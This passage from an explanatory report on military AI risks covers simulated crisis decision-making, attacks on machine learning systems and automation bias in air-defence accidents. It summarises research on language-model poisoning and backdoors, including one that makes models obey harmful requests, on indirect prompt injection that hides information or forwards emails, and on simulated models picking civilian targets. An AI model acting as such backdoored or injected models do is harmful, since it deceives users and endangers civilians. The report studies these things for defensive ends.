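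A model may contradict itself. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models repeatedly on the same crisis, allowing free-form answers. Each model's recommendations varied in substance as well as in phrasing. Two different recommendations may both be defensible, so inconsistency isn't proof of error. But a commander who has seen only one answer doesn't know whether the model would give the same advice again.

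*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined which targets models chose to attack. In 90 simulated crises, models representing states picked three actions a turn over 14 turns, from a list of 30 that included strikes on hospitals, refugee camps and other civilian sites. LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. Excluding attacks on purely military targets, the expected civilian deaths per strike also rose, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

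Half the actions on the list were attacks, and Drinkall concedes that this may have encouraged aggression. He doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave, and the three models are now old. The rise over time is still useful to know because a planning tool that works through many rounds could drift in a way that single-question tests would miss.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest set of measurements. In January and February 2026, it tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Models received a score between 0 and 1 that covered the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the protection of friendly troops. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85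 and 0.64. Li and colleagues call this drop brittleness. But cities are harder for human planners too, and the benchmark compares models only with one another, so some of the drop may reflect the difficulty of the task.

They then deleted parts of each briefing. Claude Opus 4.6's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with a fifth of the sentences missing, to 0.74 with two-fifths missing and to 0.52 with three-fifths missing. Replacing two-fifths of the tactical details with conflicting reports did more harm than deleting them, lowering the score to 0.48. How the models responded should worry a staff officer more than the lower scores, since any planner would do worse with less information. The models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. When information about terrain and nearby civilians was missing but troop numbers remained, they often just compared the numbers, and when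 reports conflicted, they tended to rely on one and ignore the other.

The models also differed widely in how well they complied with the law of armed conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 made lawful recommendations in 92 per cent of the situations that tested a legal limit, compared with 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Small models matter because a unit that has lost its network connection can't reach a large one in a data centre. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to save memory, its compliance fell to 7.5 per cent. Models that overlooked a legal limit tended to break it, which may be why asking them to reason step by step improved compliance, though only by 3.8 percentage points on average.

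A weakness of the scoring is that the three language models acting as judges were also among the nine under test. They used checklists written by military lawyers, and in a check on 27 scenarios, models using these checklists matched human experts' verdicts 85 to 93 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a score of 92 per cent from one of 31, but not to rank models a few points apart. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) instead used 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, and also found critical gaps across 21 commercial models.

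Experiments by the US Air Force give a more favourable picture of AI planning, though the tools may not have been language models. In the second of three trials in 2025, software produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that a general described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

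By the third trial, the best tool planned much better than people did. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, reports that 97 per cent of its plans were viable and tactically sound, compared with 48 per cent of those made by humans, and that the organisers saw no hallucinations. This compares the best machine with typical human performance. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, which staff added by hand as closed airfields and delays, so it was a poor test of whether developers had fixed the sensor error from the second trial. Even so, about half of the human plans failed, and an army that rejected the software because of its limits would still depend on staff who have limits too.

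### What "inherent" means

Puscas calls safety risks inherent, which could mean either that present systems have these limits or that any system that learns from data must have them. Much of what researchers have measured is inherent only in the first sense. Retraining improved Maven's recognition of tanks in Ukraine, and the Air Force's planning tools improved between trials. Naser found that larger models in the same family fabricate fewer references, although newer models aren't always better than the ones they replace. In 2023, Puscas noted that language models adapt better to unfamiliar conditions than earlier systems did, but warned that this ability brings its own safety problems.

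Progress on one type of system also may not carry over to another. Training an image recogniser on snowy photographs helps it find tanks in snow, but does not stop a language model from inventing a source. *Stop Saying "AI"* similarly argues that criticisms of one type of military AI may not apply to others.

Some of the difficulty comes from learning by example, because two rules can agree on every training image and still disagree on a new one. If every bus in the training photographs has visible windows and a long body, a model that relies on windows and a model that relies on length will both score perfectly, and they will differ only when something like snow covers the windows. Engineers can add snowy images, but no finite collection covers every condition, and war keeps producing new ones. Tanks lose their turrets, and an enemy has good reason to create scenes unlike any in the training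 data. Objectives have a similar limit, since a formula simple enough for a computer to score will usually leave out something a commander cares about.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. They defined hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer, so a model that replied "I don't know" would also be hallucinating, even though an officer would much prefer that reply to an invented one. Because the proof covers all possible inputs, it does not set a minimum error rate for the questions that an intelligence staff actually asks.

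Confident guessing seems easier to reduce than ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so they have some information about their uncertainty that their ordinary answers leave out. Kalai and colleagues want the developers of the main tests to change the scoring so that it no longer penalizes models for expressing uncertainty.

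## Security risks, the deliberate attacks on how a system learns or acts

An adversary can deliberately cause many of the failures that also happen by accident, for example by planting a false report for a language model to repeat. Puscas sorts such attacks by whether they damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses nearly the same categories, with "privacy" in place of "confidentiality". For systems that generate text or images, it adds the aim of getting round a developer's restrictions on a model, for example to obtain harmful instructions. This is closer to malicious use, because the attacker wants the model to work well.

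### The attacker's goal, knowledge and access

No defence stops every attacker, so security engineers begin with a threat model, which describes what the attacker they want to stop is trying to achieve, what they know about the system and what they can observe or change. Suppose an air force wants to protect software that finds trucks in drone video. One possible attacker is an enemy brigade that wants to hide its trucks, knows nothing about the software and can change only how the trucks look. Another is an employee of the firm that labels the training images, who can alter the labels but has no access to the trucks. Auditing the labels might catch the employee but would not stop the brigade from disguising its trucks.

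An attack is white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and internal design, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. Researchers often study white-box attacks to find the worst case, so a high success rate in such a test applies to an unusually well-informed enemy.

Keeping a model's design secret gives limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the real one. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories. In other black-box attacks, the attacker submits inputs and studies the outputs, and recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is easy with a commercial service on the internet, but the brigade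 can't submit 1,000 photographs to the enemy's drone and see the outputs.

The main attacks differ in the access they require and in what the victim is likely to notice:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | When it works | What the victim sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model extraction** copies a model's behaviour | Many answers from the model | In use | Queries that can pass for ordinary use |
| **Membership inference** finds out whether a record was in the training data | Answers, preferably with confidence scores | In use | Queries that can pass for ordinary use |
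| **Model inversion** reconstructs what a category looks like to the model | Answers, or the model itself | In use | Little or nothing |
| **Poisoning** teaches the model something false | Influence over training data or the model | In training | Worse results, either everywhere or only on chosen targets |
| **A backdoor** makes the model misbehave when it meets a trigger | Influence over training, then a way to present the trigger | Planted in training, activated in use | Normal results until the trigger appears |
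| **Evasion** disguises an input | Control over something the system observes | In use | A missing or wrong detection |
| **Prompt injection** gives a language model unauthorised instructions | A way to write to the model or into a document it will read | In use | A plausible answer or action that serves the attacker |
| **Resource exhaustion** overloads the system | A way to supply inputs | In use | Slow answers or none |

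### What a model gives away

In model extraction, the attacker records enough of a model's inputs and outputs to build a close copy. Puscas reports that the best methods recover a model almost perfectly, while Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that exact extraction is impossible. Both can be true, since two models can produce nearly identical outputs with different internal values. To test disguises, an enemy needs only the outputs to match closely, so the brigade could try hundreds of paint schemes on a copy in its own workshop. Attackers therefore often use extraction to prepare for another attack.

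Membership inference works because a model usually fits the examples it trained on better than new ones. If it is unusually accurate and confident about a record, that record was probably in its training data. Such an attack on a medical model could reveal that a particular person has a rare disease, while one on a military image recogniser could reveal that an intelligence service had already photographed a secret launcher.

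Model inversion recovers a representative example of a category instead of a particular record. Researchers have tried it mostly on image recognition, where the result might show an enemy which features the software uses to identify a launcher. An army can keep outsiders from querying a model by running it on a closed network. But if a drone carrying its model on board comes down behind enemy lines, the enemy may be able to study the model directly.

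### Corrupting what a system learns

The simplest poisoning attack changes labels, as in Puscas's example of buses marked "enemy". Ordinary tests will reveal an attack that corrupts the data so broadly that the model performs badly on everything. An attack on a few chosen targets is harder to notice, and a backdoor is harder still. A backdoored recogniser might detect trucks correctly unless they carry a certain painted symbol. Since no test image would contain the symbol, the army could test the software thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

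*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model, which would protect large language models because they train on so much text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

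The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger while otherwise writing normally. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), or 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion in the largest models' training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker might control 0.1 per cent, which would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

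A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance that users would soon notice. But Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, to create a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. The experiments don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for today's much larger models, or for a subtler aim such as making a model misjudge one country's troop movements. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

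Outside the laboratory, the known cases mostly involve systems that kept learning from material the public supplied. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after its release, because users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt the filter in Google's Gmail. An enemy could similarly corrupt military software that updates itself from what it observes in the field.

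### Why nobody has to break into the weapon

A drone may be well guarded while the data and software used to build it are not. Its developers may have started from public images, paid a contractor to label them and adapted a model that another company had trained. Puscas points out that an attacker can alter the public data or break into the developer's network without touching the drone.

Some public datasets consist only of a list of web addresses, which leaves them open to attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content, so that anyone who later downloads the dataset receives the new content. The publisher can guard against this by issuing a cryptographic fingerprint of each original file, which lets users check for changes. The fingerprint doesn't help if the file was poisoned before publication.

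An army can save data and computing time by taking a model that already recognises thousands of ordinary objects and retraining it on a smaller set of military images. The retrained model may still contain a backdoor from the original. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. An army that hires an outside firm to train its model also has to trust that firm.

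Shared software also increases the scale of an attack. A thousand drones running the same poisoned model all respond to the same trigger, whereas sabotaging their engines would take a separate operation for each drone. Puscas warns that taking control of one drone could mean taking control of every drone with the same code.

### Deceiving a finished system

An evasion attack alters a model's input rather than the model itself. Puscas describes an experiment in which researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle that image software classified as a rifle from various angles and in different lighting. In another, changes too small for a person to notice made software classify a stop sign as a yield sign.

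A patch is less subtle but easier to put on a vehicle. Unlike ordinary camouflage, which also hides an object from people, a patch can be obvious to a person and still confuse software. Confusing the software is enough when it decides which images a person will look at. If the software finds no aircraft in a photograph, an overworked analyst may never open it.

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) tested whether patches could hide parked aircraft from YOLOv2, a freely available detector. The team, which included researchers from the Dutch defence ministry, used satellite and Google Earth images. A computer repeatedly adjusted a patch's colours to lower the detector's confidence that an object was present, which took about 30 hours for each type of patch on one graphics card. The researchers then pasted the finished patches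 onto aircraft in 850 new images.

They measured the results by average precision, a score that is higher when a detector finds more aircraft with fewer false alarms. They counted the detector's results on the unaltered images as correct, so its starting score was 100 per cent. Because anything placed on an aircraft hides part of it, the researchers also tested patches of random coloured noise. A noise patch one-tenth the width and height of the box around the aircraft lowered the score only to 94.0 per cent. An adversarial patch of the same size lowered it to 37.8 per cent, so the pattern mattered far more than the area covered.

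A patch twice as wide and high reduced the score to 5.6 per cent, though noise alone at that size reduced it to 52.3 per cent. The large patch was much less effective when placed beside the aircraft, with a score of 83.3 per cent compared with 99.0 per cent for noise. A less colourful patch also did much worse, which makes it harder to fool the software without attracting a person's attention.

Adhikari and colleagues never put a printed patch on a real aircraft. They expected a similar effect because they had rotated the patches and varied their contrast during training, but fading paint, moving shadows or a drone approaching from the side could change the result. They had also designed the patches with full access to the detector. Later work filled some of these gaps. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports falls in average precision of up to 87.86 per cent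 with knowledge of the detector and 85.48 per cent without it, and successful physical tests at reduced scale. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes a test in which a printed patch lowered an aerial detector's score for the presence of an object by 25 to 85 per cent.

A patch can also reveal the vehicle it is meant to hide. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, made 24 patches and added them digitally to buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone images. The patches reduced the vehicle detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. A second program, trained to look for patches, scored 0.68. The patches were about 24 per cent easier to detect than the bare vehicles, and an army could run both programs.

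The patch finder detected most unfamiliar patches about as well as those it had been trained on. But it scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patches, one of which hid vehicles better than any other patch. An enemy who knew about the patch finder would presumably choose that kind.

### Instructions hidden in a document

Language models, unlike image recognisers, receive their instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by inserting text that the model treats as an instruction. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and enters the text, while in an indirect one, someone else targets the user by hiding it in a web page, email or report that the model will read. Puscas describes research in which attackers hid instructions in images and sound recordings.

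Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to summarise 40 reports from public sources, and one contains an instruction to leave out any mention of a certain bridge. The analyst may receive a fluent summary that omits the bridge. Researchers have shown that indirect injections like this one can make models suppress information, misstate their sources and forward private emails to an attacker. They have also shown that an injected email could contain instructions for a model to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book.

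Vassilev and colleagues concluded in March 2025 that the models of the time remained "highly vulnerable" to direct injection and that no available defence fully protected against indirect injection. These conclusions are a judgement based on published evaluations rather than a single success rate, and developers have since replaced those models.

Armed forces still have reason to worry, because they increasingly want agents, which are language models that can use other software and carry out tasks. An injected instruction can change what an agent does as well as what it writes. Under Project Griffin, for instance, the US Army aims to build agents that monitor its networks and automatically respond to intruders. These agents need permission to change the network they protect, which makes them valuable to anyone who can misdirect them. In August 2026 an Army official warned that vulnerable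 agents would give adversaries more to attack (*Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, 2026).

### Slowing a system down

An attack on availability can succeed without causing any wrong answers. Puscas describes "sponge" inputs, which make a neural network use far more energy and computing time than usual. The delay matters most in a moving machine. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and processes ten images a second travels two metres between images. If an attack cuts the processing rate to one image a second, the drone travels 20 metres between images, which could be enough to hit a building that its software would otherwise have recognised in time.

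An attacker can slow a language model by injecting an instruction to complete a long task before answering, or disable part of it with an instruction not to use its search tool. Poisoning can also make a model too inaccurate to use. The crew may at first suspect an overloaded computer or a bad connection and lose time looking for a fault that isn't there.

### Why the flaws are hard to patch

Programmers can often fix a security hole in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines and sending out an update. When a trained model misidentifies an aircraft carrying an adversarial patch, there is no faulty line to rewrite, because the mistake comes from the same millions of values that let the model recognise other aircraft. Engineers usually have to retrain the model, then test it again in case the retraining has made something else worse.

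The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training. Engineers generate disguised images, label them correctly and add them to the training data, generating new ones as the model improves. This takes a lot of computing and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose it reduces accuracy on ordinary images from 96 to 90 per cent but raises accuracy on disguised ones from 20 to 60 per cent. The retrained model makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 13 per cent of the images are disguised. An army might still prefer it when disguises are rarer, because an enemy will disguise the things it most wants to protect.

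The defence may also fail against an attack that the engineers didn't include. Puscas quotes experts who compare the work to "whack-a-mole", since fixing one weakness leaves others open and a model can become too specialised in resisting one attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting disguised inputs, and another that defeated 13 published defences with attacks designed for each. Many defences had looked strong because their inventors had tested them only against existing attacks.

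Some methods offer guarantees, but within narrow limits. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which provably resists changes up to a certain size. A brightly coloured patch may exceed that size. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check how a network will behave, but it requires too much computation for large models. To protect against the theft of training data, engineers can use differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a model's output. It reduces the model's accuracy somewhat and does not stop an attacker from copying the model.

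With language models, limiting the damage from prompt injection may be more realistic than promising to prevent it entirely. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems to assume that a model exposed to hostile text will sometimes obey it. An army could have one model read outside documents and allow only a second model, which never sees them directly, to send orders. Injected text might still result in a misleading summary for an analyst, but it couldn't trigger orders to a supply convoy.

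### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Critics of the more alarming claims point out that many attacks take a lot of work. Puscas accepts this, noting that an attacker may need large amounts of data or many rounds of trial and error to work out how a system was built. Work by Souly and colleagues weakens the point about data, at least for language models. For evasion, writing the software may be the easy part, since researchers in one study wrote several versions of an attack in an afternoon. Finding out which detector the enemy uses is harder, as is making a disguise that still works in rain, from an unexpected angle and against a thermal camera.

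Real attackers also seem to prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 deliberate disguises among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of calculating an optimal pattern. In another case, US prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service. Simple tricks like these make sophisticated attacks less necessary, but their use is poor evidence that the systems are safe.

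The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to test directly whether these attacks threaten battlefield systems. It was to assemble a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack systems that the armed forces might use within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* page says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

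*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by the programme's manager, marks eight points where an attacker could interfere, from the scenery in front of a sensor to the database, the model and the feed that supplies it in use. The red team may combine physical disguises, hacking and electronic interference, as long as they make the AI fail. The 24-month plan has two nine-month rounds. In one, the red team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle crossing rough terrain, and in the other it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive varying amounts of information about its targets and must consider several sensors at once. Both conditions address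 weaknesses of the patch studies.

Bastian proposes to measure the red team's effectiveness, *R*, as follows:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

For the ground vehicle, *P* is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 20 kilometres an hour to 8, so that *P* is 0.4, while *T* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.3. With equal weights, *R* is 2.5. If the team finds an attack with the same *T* and *C* that slows the vehicle to 4 kilometres an hour, *R* rises by 20 per cent to 3.0, which is the improvement the programme requires by the third of four experiments in each round.

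Including time and cost is sensible, because an attack that takes a year to prepare is less of a threat than one that takes a day. Bastian also calls 1/*R* a proxy for the security risk, but 1/*R* falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging, so a lower value means a higher risk.

The plan covers recognition and navigation software but not language models. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said industry was already testing language models this way but neglecting the older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield systems.

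## Human–machine interaction risks, from trusting a system too much or too little

Militaries often rely on an operator to catch a system's mistakes, whether bad weather or sabotage caused them. The operator must judge whether the system is right, sometimes within seconds. Two air-defence accidents show how that judgement can fail, and how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether the person or the machine was at fault. In 2003, US Patriot batteries fired at what their software had wrongly identified as missiles, and destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's computers were tracking it correctly.

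### Trust and calibration

Puscas adopts Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Operators need trust largely because they cannot check every output. They cannot, for example, recalculate a radar track by hand while a missile approaches. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, since an operator who distrusts a system may still follow it when there is no time to do anything else.

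Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The hypothetical image software was right on 98 per cent of clear images but only 60 per cent of snowy ones, or about 96 per cent overall. An operator who always expected 96 per cent accuracy would trust the software slightly too little in clear weather and far too much in snow. To calibrate their trust well, operators therefore need to know when a system tends to fail as well as how often.

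Puscas cites research that traces differences in trust to a person's lasting attitude to automation, the current situation, and past experience with the system. Experience seems the most reliable guide to how far to trust a system, but it covers only conditions the operator has already met.

Over-reliance leads to two kinds of error, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation raised no alarm, as when a drone operator misses a tank that the software didn't flag. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the automation, as when an operator approves a strike on a bus that the software labelled a truck. Under-reliance can do as much harm, for example when an operator dismisses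 a correct warning of an incoming missile.

### Why operators stop checking

Complacency tends to follow a long run of good performance. If an operator checks 100 alerts a shift and one alert in 1,000 is wrong, an error turns up about once in ten shifts, so on most shifts the operator finds no errors. Kahn and colleagues quote Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who wrote after testing the company's Autopilot that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails or calls.

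A heavy workload can have the same effect. Operators with several jobs shift their attention to whatever the automation isn't handling, and Puscas notes that this leads them to over-trust it. Shifting attention this way is reasonable as long as the automation works. Too little work is also a problem, because people are bad at watching a screen for hours when nothing happens. After the 2003 shootings, the US Army general in charge of air-defence training asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

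Operators also lose skills they don't practise. Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" arise because designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to operators. If software handles 99 of every 100 radar tracks, the crew must handle the one it can't, without the practice they would have got from the 99 ordinary ones. In 2009 ice on an Air France aircraft caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues point out that automation had made stalls rare, and that a flurry of alerts made this one hard to recognise.

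Time pressure makes these problems worse. A pilot who has only been monitoring the autopilot must work out the aircraft's height, speed and surroundings before acting, whereas one who has been flying already knows them. Design can shorten or lengthen that delay. Puscas adds that the interface may be a remote operator's only view of what is happening where the system is.

A bad interface can also lead people to rely on a system too little. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes the touch-screen steering on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. Sailors regularly disabled the screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and ignored fault warnings because the displays were hard to read. The captain, who couldn't understand some of the automated functions, had got used to running the system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards. The crew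 had good reasons to distrust the system, but their workarounds exposed them to other faults. In 2017 they lost track of which station controlled which propeller, and the ship hit an oil tanker, killing ten sailors.

### User, design and organisation

Kahn and colleagues group the causes of automation bias by whether someone could intervene with the user, in the technical design or in the organisation. Their example for users is again Tesla, whose drivers often learn what the car can do by trying it. In December 2023 the company recalled two million cars because their controls might not prevent drivers from misusing automated steering. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and a written summary that drivers could ignore, but it included no training.

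Kahn and colleagues compare how Airbus and Boeing design their aircraft. Airbus sets hard limits that stop a pilot from flying the aircraft dangerously, while Boeing warns the pilot but leaves the final decision to them. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, so Kahn and colleagues put more weight on consistency than on the choice of approach. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to its 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

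An organisation's rules, training and routines influence how much its people rely on a system. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar, identify them and can fire without a human order. The Army encouraged its crews to trust the system, whereas the Navy had several sailors identify each radar track and warned them in training that parts of AEGIS could fail.

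The framework helps an investigator look beyond the operator who fired the weapon. It can't show how much each level contributed, because Kahn and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the levels. They also omit stress and time pressure from the task-specific factors, although both affected the crews in the Patriot and *Vincennes* accidents.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace, where misidentification is more likely.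 Early studies found its software too brittle for automatic use against aircraft, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984 it told crews not to use automatic mode.

In 1991, Iraq fired Scud missiles that left too little time for a person to control every step of a Patriot engagement. Patriot's reputation rose, and the Army came to trust automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper but persuaded nobody. According to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default.

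At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, and received no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

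The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, though nobody died. Commanders had meanwhile put the Patriot launchers on standby as a safeguard. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but officers now had a chance to check again before anything could fire.

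About a week later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley describes how an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the Patriot missile approached the supposed target, it switched on its seeker, which found no ballistic missile and locked on to a nearby F-18 instead, and the pilot died.

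An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The safeguard had created a new way to fail, since lifting it amounted to an order to fire.

Accounts differ on how long the crews had to decide. Puscas says operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, while the Ministry of Defence found that the crew facing the Tornado had about a minute. The figures may refer to different modes. A ten-second veto window is consistent with automatic mode, but Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

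### Did the Patriot system fail?

Puscas uses the shootings as a main example of human–machine interaction risk and attributes them to several related causes, "though not to a failure of the system itself". The operators had little time, confusing displays and poor training, and they trusted the system "without question".

But the system did misidentify what it was tracking. The British inquiry found that programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, not on those Iraq was likely to have. The criteria were so broad that an aircraft descending to land without a working IFF could meet them. This was a specification problem, because the computer correctly applied rules that were wrong for that war. The false track before the F-18 shooting was a plainer error. Ding explains that Patriot radars positioned close together could produce "ghost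 tracks" of nonexistent missiles when they followed the same aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also faulted the machine. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions of the war. The US military's investigation of the Tornado put more emphasis on the aircraft, blaming the transponder and finding no negligence by the crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause.

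Puscas's statement is defensible if a system fails only when it breaks down or doesn't meet its written requirements. Ding criticises that narrow definition because investigators who use it tend to blame the crew for everything else. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as Puscas reports, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor included it in training. The operators, who hadn't heard about the fault, relied on the system more than its performance warranted, and the system performed worse than it should have. The shootings therefore belong in both the safety and the human–machine interaction categories.

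An army that treated the problem as only human or only technical might also repair too little. It might retrain its crews without correcting the missile criteria, or correct the criteria but leave crews inclined to believe the system's next error. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF system, giving operators more control and setting safe corridors for returning aircraft, which help whether the mistake is the machine's or the operator's.

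It is uncertain whether a better crew would have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Ding doubts that experience would have reduced the risk much, because operators had so little time and information to overrule the system. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile.

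### The *Vincennes* and a track that was right

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with AEGIS, was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. Military aircraft also used the airfield, an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The crew reported that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. About four minutes after it appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

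AEGIS had supplied accurate data showing that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian IFF code. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* adds that another American ship, the USS *Sides*, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired. Kahn and colleagues present the accident as a case of bias against automation, in a navy that taught crews to be sceptical of the system. If that is right, the crew trusted the system too little, the opposite of the Patriot operators' mistake.

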